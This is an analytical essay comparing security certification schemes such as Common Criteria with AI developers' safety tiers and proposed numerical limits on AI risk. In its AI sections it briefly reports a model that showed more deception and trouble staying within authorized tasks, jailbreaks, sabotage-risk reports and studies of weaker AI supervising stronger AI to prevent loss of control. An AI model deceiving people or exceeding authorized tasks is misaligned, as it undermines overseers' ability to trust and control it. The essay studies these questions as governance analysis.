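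GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) describes some benefits of evaluation. NIAP officials said that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited thought that evaluations had improved how they developed products, and 15 of 18 surveyed agencies that had bought evaluated products reported benefits. But ten agencies found that the listed products were not the latest versions, so an agency might have to choose between an evaluated product and one with newer security fixes.

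Two or three fixes per product could be all of a product's flaws or, if it had 100, too few to improve it much. Vendors could also remove a flawed feature from the evaluation without repairing it. GAO wanted NIAP to consider collecting figures on findings and fixes, but the laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with the vendors. Those figures would still need to be compared with the flaws found later, ideally alongside similar unevaluated products.

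In *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)*, Larsen, Burton and colleagues (2006) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, examined more than 750 comments from people involved with the scheme. They called it "a useful and significant service" but could not get enough evidence on costs and benefits to make a business case for it. They also found no reliable evidence that any alternative was clearly better. Evaluations often led vendors to modify their products, which may make them safer, or to modify their claims, which only makes the description of the existing product more accurate.

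According to Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Shapiro took a similar middle position, calling evaluation no worse than other kinds of inspection but "not cost-effective".

### From assurance levels to product profiles

The United States then abandoned the levels. In October 2008, NIAP still accepted products for evaluation if they followed a US government protection profile or aimed for EAL4 or above. It announced changes to its profiles in 2009, and within a few years it had stopped issuing certificates by EAL.

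NIAP's director, Janine Pedersen, explained why it moved away from assurance levels in Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology*. The same levels were meant to fit every technology, and evaluation had become "much more of a paperwork exercise" than a test of the product. Officials also found the levels too subjective, because two laboratories could examine the same product and reach very different results. Working groups from industry, government and universities now write a profile for each type of product, such as firewalls or mobile phones. Under the new system, two Samsung phones passed evaluation before they went on sale.

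The profiles also limit a vendor's freedom to choose an easy target. *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, by the evaluation company atsec, explains that a product must conform exactly to an approved profile. Since February 2025, NIAP has also required the profile to cover the main purpose for which the vendor markets the product. A vendor can no longer get a US certificate for a phone by having only a minor feature evaluated. Another policy, described in atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, defines which known vulnerabilities keep a product off the approved list.

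When each type of product has a single profile, vendors can't use a higher EAL to show that a product resists stronger attackers. A buyer who faces a foreign intelligence service gets the same evaluation as one who faces ordinary criminals, unless the profile provides for both.

Governments in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept each other's certificates, so vendors don't have to repeat an evaluation for each country. The arrangement originally covered levels up to EAL4. At a meeting in September 2012, according to the CCRA, all members supported shared international profiles, but two objected to capping recognition of other certificates at EAL2. The new arrangement included the cap anyway. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, dates the new arrangement's ratification to September 8, 2014.

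Member governments still recognize certificates based on a shared profile, as well as evaluations up to EAL2 and flaw remediation. If an EAL4 certificate isn't based on a shared profile, they no longer have to accept the work above EAL2. The arrangement had 31 members by 2023, according to NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023). Several European governments kept a separate agreement that covers higher levels, mainly for smart cards and similar devices.

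### Two flaws in highly certified chips

High EALs have lasted longest in smart cards and security chips. These products do a few well-defined jobs, which makes deep evaluation practical, so they are a favorable case for the levels. Researchers have still found serious flaws in chips that passed evaluation.

In October 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues) described a flaw called ROCA in a software library from the chipmaker Infineon. The library generated encryption keys much weaker than their length suggested. For some key lengths, an attacker could work out the private half of a key from the public half alone. The flaw had gone unnoticed since at least 2012, including in chips certified at EAL5 with additional requirements. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

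The second flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, longer than the first. *EUCLEAK* (2024), by Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab, showed that another Infineon library could leak information about a secret key while creating a digital signature. During those 14 years, products containing the flaw passed about 80 evaluations at the highest Common Criteria levels of resistance to attack. The affected products included YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in to their accounts.

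Either those 80 evaluations were not independent or each had only a small chance of finding the flaw. If they had been independent and each had a 10 percent chance of finding it, all 80 would miss it only about once in 4,600 cases. Evaluators probably shared methods and relied on earlier results for the same library, so later evaluations were likely to miss what earlier ones had missed. Repeated certification can therefore make a product look far better examined than it is. Backup generators present a similar problem, because they can all fail from a common cause.

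### Certificates compared with known vulnerabilities

Two flaws are too few to show whether higher levels usually help. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) used software to gather the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. The software matched the certified products to the US government's National Vulnerability Database by vendor, product name and version number.

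Janovsky and colleagues found that certain security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is some evidence that parts of the certification process are worthwhile. They also emphasize that critical flaws, including ROCA, have appeared in products with high assurance levels.

The association doesn't show that the requirements caused the improvement. Vendors tend to choose certain requirements for certain types of product, and more researchers examine some types than others. Anyone can download an operating system and look for flaws, but studying a smart card takes special equipment. The card could have fewer reported vulnerabilities because it is safer or because fewer people looked. The matching is also imperfect. Nearly 90 percent of the matches that Janovsky and colleagues checked by hand were correct, and a stricter method would have missed more real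 matches.

The project may be more useful for dealing with flaws after someone finds them. Many certified products contain other certified products. A passport chip, for example, may use a certified encryption library. If the library has a flaw, passport owners need to know, but the references linking the products are scattered across thousands of documents. The software maps these references automatically, and *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) examines them in more detail.

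### The European scheme in 2026

The European Union has its own version of Common Criteria certification, called EUCC. The European Commission adopted it in January 2024, and it took effect in February 2025. Member states had until February 2026 to finish evaluations already started under their national schemes, so EUCC has now replaced those schemes for the products it covers.

EUCC keeps the technical requirements of Common Criteria but groups certificates into two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", based on how strong an attacker the evaluators consider when they look for vulnerabilities. Unlike NIAP, EUCC still uses grades, but they reflect resistance to attack more directly than EALs do.

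Certificates normally last at most five years. When someone reports a possible vulnerability, the holder has to analyze how it affects the certified product, and authorities can suspend or withdraw the certificate. These rules would help most with flaws that someone has already reported. A product with the EUCLEAK flaw could have gone through two five-year renewals before anyone discovered the flaw, unless the new evaluators used different methods. It is too early to tell from the scheme's record whether it works better than the older ones.

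### A security estimate that failed in 60 hours

Cryptographers quantify security by how much work the best known attack would take, not by a failure rate. They usually state this in bits, with each additional bit doubling the work. A claim of 128 bits means that the attack would take about 2^128 operations.

HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

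For a key with a claimed strength of 128 bits, halving the strength would cut the attacker's work from 2^128 operations to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK itself had not changed, but the old estimate of its strength stopped being valid when someone found a better attack. Publishing a mathematical result can make a cryptographic key much weaker, but it does not make a valve fail more often.

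The standards process still worked as intended, since nobody had deployed HAWK and its designers abandoned it quickly. But two years without a successful attack provided less assurance than it seemed to, because it reflected only what reviewers at the time could find. A new kind of reviewer found more in less than three days of work. Common Criteria's attack ratings could become outdated in the same way if AI models reduce the time and expertise that attacks need.

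### What certification costs an attacker

Defenders of Common Criteria object that critics judge certificates against assurances nobody gave. Jarvis argued that the security target defines what evaluators examined, and that buyers who compare products by EAL alone are misusing the scheme. GAO noted that the US committee that sets security policy for classified systems had also warned that being on the approved list does not by itself make a product secure. This is a fair defense of the evaluators but a weaker one of the levels, which encourage this misuse because it is easier to put a single digit in a contract than to read a security target. Government agencies were still asking for particular EALs almost two years after NIAP had stopped issuing them.

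The better argument for high levels is that they make attacks harder to carry out. EUCLEAK required physical possession of the device, specialized equipment and considerable skill, so it was of little use to a criminal trying to break into thousands of accounts. Roche advised that logging in with an affected device was still safer than not using one. Evaluators at the higher levels look for attacks by skilled people with good equipment, which probably removes many easier attacks too.

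ROCA is harder to reconcile with this argument. An attacker didn't need to touch the chip, so the chip's defenses against physical tampering made no difference. One weak library exposed hundreds of thousands of identity cards at once.

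## How AI safety tiers were written, applied and revised

AI developers have used graded safety schemes only since 2023, so the evidence on them comes mostly from the companies' own policies and decisions. Anthropic has the longest record. It put one demanding level into effect, found it very hard to tell when a model had reached a threshold, and then stopped defining levels for future models.

### AI Safety Levels from 2023 to 2025

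Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company modeled the policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels, the four grades that determine how laboratories contain the microbes they study. ASL-1 was for systems, such as chess programs, that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree.

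A weakness of the biosafety comparison is that a laboratory usually knows which virus it has and what that virus does to people, while an AI developer has to discover what a model can do after training it. The developer's tests may miss some capabilities.

Under the policy's if-then commitments, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model passed a certain level of ability. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

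After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported a few shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The policy also called for a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the danger threshold, but the tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had added much risk, which is plausible. However, it resolved two of the problems by relaxing the rules, extending the testing interval from three months to six and dropping the sixfold margin because nobody could measure it reliably.

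The October 2024 version also limited the term ASL to safeguards, where before it had applied to models as well. Separate capability thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed, so a model that was dangerous in biology could get stronger protection there without needing it everywhere. Anthropic replaced its fixed list of tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company but made it harder for outsiders to say in advance what would count as crossing a threshold.

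Anthropic made two smaller revisions shortly before ASL-3 took effect. In March 2025, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. On May 14, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It argued that misuse of biological knowledge would more likely come from many users getting around the safeguards than from a few employees stealing the model. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could revise its own standard just before having to meet it, which aircraft makers cannot do.

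### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 later in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons.

The protections include classifiers, separate AI programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic can exempt trusted users, such as biologists, from some of this screening. It also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, and has added controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

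Anthropic reports that the policy led it to develop better classifiers and that implementing the whole standard was feasible at reasonable cost. This is the best evidence that an AI tier changed what a company did, but it is self-reported and covers the work done rather than the harm prevented. Like a software developer who has met every DO-178C objective, Anthropic can show that the safeguards exist without knowing how often they will fail.

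### Why Anthropic stopped defining future levels

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It replaced the planned higher levels with a recommendation that, at each capability threshold, developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for its existing safeguards, but says that listing specific controls for future models is too rigid.

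One of several reasons Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. By then, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing such tests doesn't show that a model would help an amateur make a weapon. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results are in.

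This ambiguity weakened Anthropic's case for an industry-wide rule. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it could say only that it might have crossed one. It also found that the US government had come to favor competitiveness over safety regulation.

Another reason was the cost of the higher levels, which Anthropic illustrated with the work of RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop from stealing a model:

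| RAND security level | Attacker that the developer could probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations |

RAND's levels resemble those of Common Criteria, which also grade a product partly by the attacker it must resist. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and said reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. If a policy requires a company to meet a level that is not yet possible before continuing, the company has to stop, break its promise or rewrite the level. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

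It also argued that a developer who pauses alone may not make the world safer, because companies with weaker protections would then set the pace of development. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations call for roughly SL4 security for AI that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for AI that could automate research. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

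Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development are conditional. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety. If competitors with such models all have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether these conditions apply.

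### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), assessed the rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They initially disliked it, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They thought this made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and would have attracted more attention than a report that admits high risk while justifying a release.

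Anthropic's old commitment to pause was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the 2024 version broadened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they fault it for letting people think the promise was binding. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then.

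Williams and Freund came to view the rewrite more favorably because of what Anthropic added. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that explains why it considers continued development justified. The reports also cover models it uses only internally, if those pose significant extra risks. The existing ASL-3 protections remained. Williams and Freund concluded that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow.

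The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Boeing had a similar incentive when it classified MCAS on the 737 MAX as "major", because a lower grade meant less work, though neither case need involve bad faith. Removing those consequences may make Anthropic more candid about its models' abilities, but it does so by making the threshold matter less. Williams and Freund also point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

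External review addresses part of this problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in the first Risk Report. In its original review, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Outside reviewers should be free to publish such criticism, but under the policy they cannot block a model. The final decision belongs to Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

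### The changing threshold for automated research

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI could bring other dangerous abilities before anyone is ready for them.

| Policy version | When a model or the company meets the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | AI R&D-4: a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. AI R&D-5: a model can dramatically accelerate AI progress |
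| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to more acceleration |

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. Reaching it would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it liked, and it voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed AI R&D-4.

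The current wording, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), defines a doubling precisely. If developers normally increase computing power threefold and the efficiency of their methods threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means achieving two years' gains in one:

9 × 9 = 81

Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

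Version 3.4 also excludes a case that the earlier wording left unclear. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace as easy improvements ran out, but AI tools restored the old pace. The tools would be doubling the rate of progress, but the threshold would not be met because the overall trend would show no acceleration. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace, and says this point has been difficult to pin down. The revision makes sense for that purpose, but it also means that a company could depend heavily on AI to do its research without reaching the threshold.

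### METR's findings and the November determination

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was close to the threshold. Its August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen the private version of the report and, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), calculated from its figures that the acceleration was 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the private version acknowledged that a figure above two was plausible. Describing 1.97 as "less than two" is accurate, but it hides how close the company was to the threshold.

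On November 5, METR also published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks of work with internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

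The main measurement is a combined score from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The benchmark data alone therefore can't show whether progress had doubled, just as three accidents can't show whether reactors meet a core-damage limit of 10^-4.

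The answer also depends on how one reads the policy. The policy requires a doubling relative to both the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI and the rate it would expect without such help. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, then without AI it would now be about 1.18 times as fast:

1.9 ÷ 1.18 = 1.6

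On this reading, what had been observed did not yet meet the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra read the policy and the findings differently and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Both readings are defensible, even though the current definition is the most detailed yet.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Keeping research methods from competitors may well be safer, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. Bot Mutiny also notes METR's disclosure that publicly criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

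Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a securities filing for its stock market debut. According to Zinner, the filing based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what Anthropic had observed from current models. The day before the filing, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's expected pace of progress.

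Acting on expectations makes sense here because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is over. Anthropic admits in the filing that it noticed one past acceleration only afterward. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic does not identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

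Anthropic says that once the threshold is met, it will keep detailed logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior. It also plans to pursue ambitious security projects, examine its models for harmful tendencies and submit its Risk Reports to outside review. The industry recommendation at this threshold is security of about SL4, but Anthropic doesn't have to reach that level before training its next model. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, still listed version 3.4 as current.

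### The delay that followed

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next Claude model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said the delay was not a response to a specific incident (Ortutay, 2026). The first stage of training moved from November to January (Gangwar, 2026), and Amodei could extend the delay if progress on safety is unsatisfactory in January (Johnson, 2026). Eadicicco (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

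The policy's plans for the automated-research threshold do not include a delay like this, so Anthropic apparently did more than the policy required. That is some evidence against the view that dropping the pause commitment left it unwilling to slow down. But Anthropic chose the delay at its own discretion and can end it the same way. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement also came amid growing criticism from people who work on AI safety. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors do not seem to have considered the delay very costly.

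Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes limiting the speed of such self-improvement by law, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for much stronger models. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of models that cross certain thresholds without better safeguards. Such a law would restore much of what version 3.0 removed from Anthropic's own commitments, and it would bind competitors too.

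### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with four risk levels from Low to Critical. The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could create new ones. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It applies the levels separately to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

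OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, because the model could be stolen or cause harm before release. In July 2025, OpenAI applied the High safeguards for biology to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without proof that the model had reached the High threshold, much as Anthropic had done with ASL-3.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A similar clause would leave a graded scheme for aircraft of little use, because Airbus could relax its requirements if Boeing did.

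In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. The decision does not seem to have resulted from either the High or the Critical level. Those levels describe what a model is able to do, whereas these problems concern how it tends to behave, so a less capable model could fail the same tests.

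The cancellation is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety, but weaker evidence that tiers work, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

### Google DeepMind's levels and the EU code

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, defines critical capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and recommends security levels for each, based on RAND's. The company has also begun to address models that might undermine human control.

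Google's tests include alert thresholds, which a model should reach before it reaches the critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. Such an early warning is a sensible response to ambiguous tests, but it works only if the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is larger than the gain in capability from one model to the next. Anthropic found that it could not measure such a gap reliably.

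The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must define their own measurable tiers for each major risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. Developers must also leave a margin for error and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, they must restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market.

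Developers can define their own tiers, much as a vendor can write its own security target under Common Criteria, so two companies could comply while using very different thresholds. But the European Commission can demand information and fine a developer that breaches the AI Act, which gives the code more force than a policy the developer enforces on itself. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with that law, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

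### OpenAI's proposal to measure capability by perplexity

On November 30, 2026, the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits that would apply across companies. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit in stages. To pass each stage, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

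Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. If the model gave the tokens that actually appeared the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

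The proposal would avoid some of the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic. Perplexity is a continuous number that developers can calculate during training with little extra computation, whereas a laboratory trial with human volunteers may take longer than the time between one model and the next. But perplexity is not a numerical safety target, because it measures ability rather than harm.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful results. This training can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long tasks without making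 it better at predicting text, so two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks.

Kaplan also considers perplexity easy to game. Even without bad intent, the figure depends on how developers split the text into tokens. Suppose a model needs 1,000 bits to identify a passage. If its developer splits the passage into 250 tokens, that is 4 bits per token and a perplexity of 2^4, or 16. If another developer splits it into 500 tokens, equally good predictions give 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4. Measuring per character would fix this, but a company could still deliberately make its model worse at predicting the test passages without weakening its other abilities.

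The objections are strong enough that perplexity shouldn't be the only limit. It might still be useful as a trigger for closer examination, particularly early in training, before reinforcement learning has had much effect.

### AI tiers compared with SILs, DALs and EALs

The older schemes assign a level before or during design, based on an analysis of what could go wrong or what an attacker might try. AI developers assign a tier mostly by testing a model that already exists, so if they are unsure about the tests, they are also unsure which tier applies. Engineers may doubt whether Level A work makes an airliner's flight control software safe enough, but they rarely doubt that the software could contribute to a crash and so belongs at that level.

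AI tiers also depend more on the developer's own judgment. An aviation regulator can refuse to approve an aircraft, whereas outside reviewers such as METR can publicly contradict an AI company but cannot stop a release. None of the AI tiers guarantees a particular failure rate, although developers could combine tiers with numerical limits on risk.

| Scheme | What triggers a level | What the level requires | Who checks | What happens if the requirements are not met |
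| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL | The risk reduction still needed after other protections | A failure rate and architecture checks for hardware, recommended techniques for software | An assessor, from a separate organization at SIL 4 | The company cannot claim the level and must improve the function or add protection |
| DAL | The worst failure condition to which the software could contribute | Up to 71 objectives, up to 30 of them with independent checks | Company staff, then the aviation regulator | The regulator can refuse approval, or ground the aircraft later |
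| EAL | A choice by the developer, customer or regulator | Design evidence, tests and a search for exploitable flaws | Evaluators, overseen by a national body | The product gets no certificate at that level |
| Anthropic's thresholds | A model's abilities, or the observed or expected pace of AI progress | ASL-3 safeguards for weapons risks, and company plans and Risk Reports for others | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases | Anthropic reports the gap, and delays only under certain conditions or by choice |
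| OpenAI's High and Critical | A model's ability to contribute to severe harm | Adequate safeguards before release, and during development at Critical | OpenAI, sometimes with outside testers | OpenAI should hold back the model, but may adjust its rules if a competitor does not |
| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | A model's abilities, with earlier alert thresholds | Security and deployment measures suited to the level | Google DeepMind, sometimes with outside testers | Google should withhold release until it judges the safeguards adequate |
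| EU code's risk tiers | Mainly a model's abilities, at thresholds the developer sets | Safeguards, a safety margin and a reasoned case that the risk is acceptable | The developer and outside evaluators, with oversight by the European Commission | The developer must restrict or withhold the model, and the Commission can impose fines for breaches of the AI Act |

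## Estimates of AI risk and proposed numerical limits

AI tiers specify which safeguards a developer should apply, but not how much risk may remain afterward. Some researchers want to set a numerical limit on the remaining risk, as aviation and nuclear regulators have. Checking whether a model meets such a limit is much harder than choosing one, because the risk estimates rest on judgments that can differ by a factor of ten or more.

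### Limits on extinction and loss of control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested that the risk of human extinction from AI should be no more than about one in 100 million per year. The argument starts from nuclear power. Society already demands a very low annual probability of a meltdown, and extinction would be incomparably worse, so its limit should be lower still. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths at Russell's limit would be:

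10^-8 per year × 8 billion = 80 per year

Each person's risk would be a hundredth of the level that British regulators consider broadly acceptable. The limit is therefore strict but roughly consistent with limits in other industries, especially if one also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent.

No developer could show from experience that it meets this limit. Under the formula for failure-free testing, a developer would need 460 million years without an extinction to reach 99 percent confidence, so the evidence would have to come from calculation or proof.

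In 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that each AI company calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who wanted to know the odds that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark himself calculated it at about 90 percent.

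That figure is much less reliable than a physics calculation. Tegmark and three students studied games in which a weaker AI tries to supervise a stronger one in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). At one fixed gap in ability, the supervisor succeeded 52 percent of the time in a debate but only 9 percent in a wargame. The probability of losing control would be 48 or 91 percent, depending on which game is more like the real problem, and nobody knows which one is.

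### Limits on expected harm

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest using numerical limits less directly. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to work out which AI abilities would push risk above that level. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on tests for those abilities, because estimates of risk are still unreliable. The NRC similarly uses limits on core damage to check whether a reactor meets the agency's health objectives.

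Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to develop common minimum thresholds for all frontier developers. For cyberattacks, they start with the expected harm from each type of attack:

expected harm per year = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

One estimate of AI risk multiplies the harm AI adds by a factor for how easily attackers can get the model. The factor is 1 for a public service, 2 for a model whose weights anyone can download, and almost zero for a model that stays inside the company.

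They compare the result with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law's figure applies to a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues add up a year of mostly small crimes, so they treat it only as a rough reference. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they get:

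| How the developer releases the model | Added harm per year |
| --- | --- |
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

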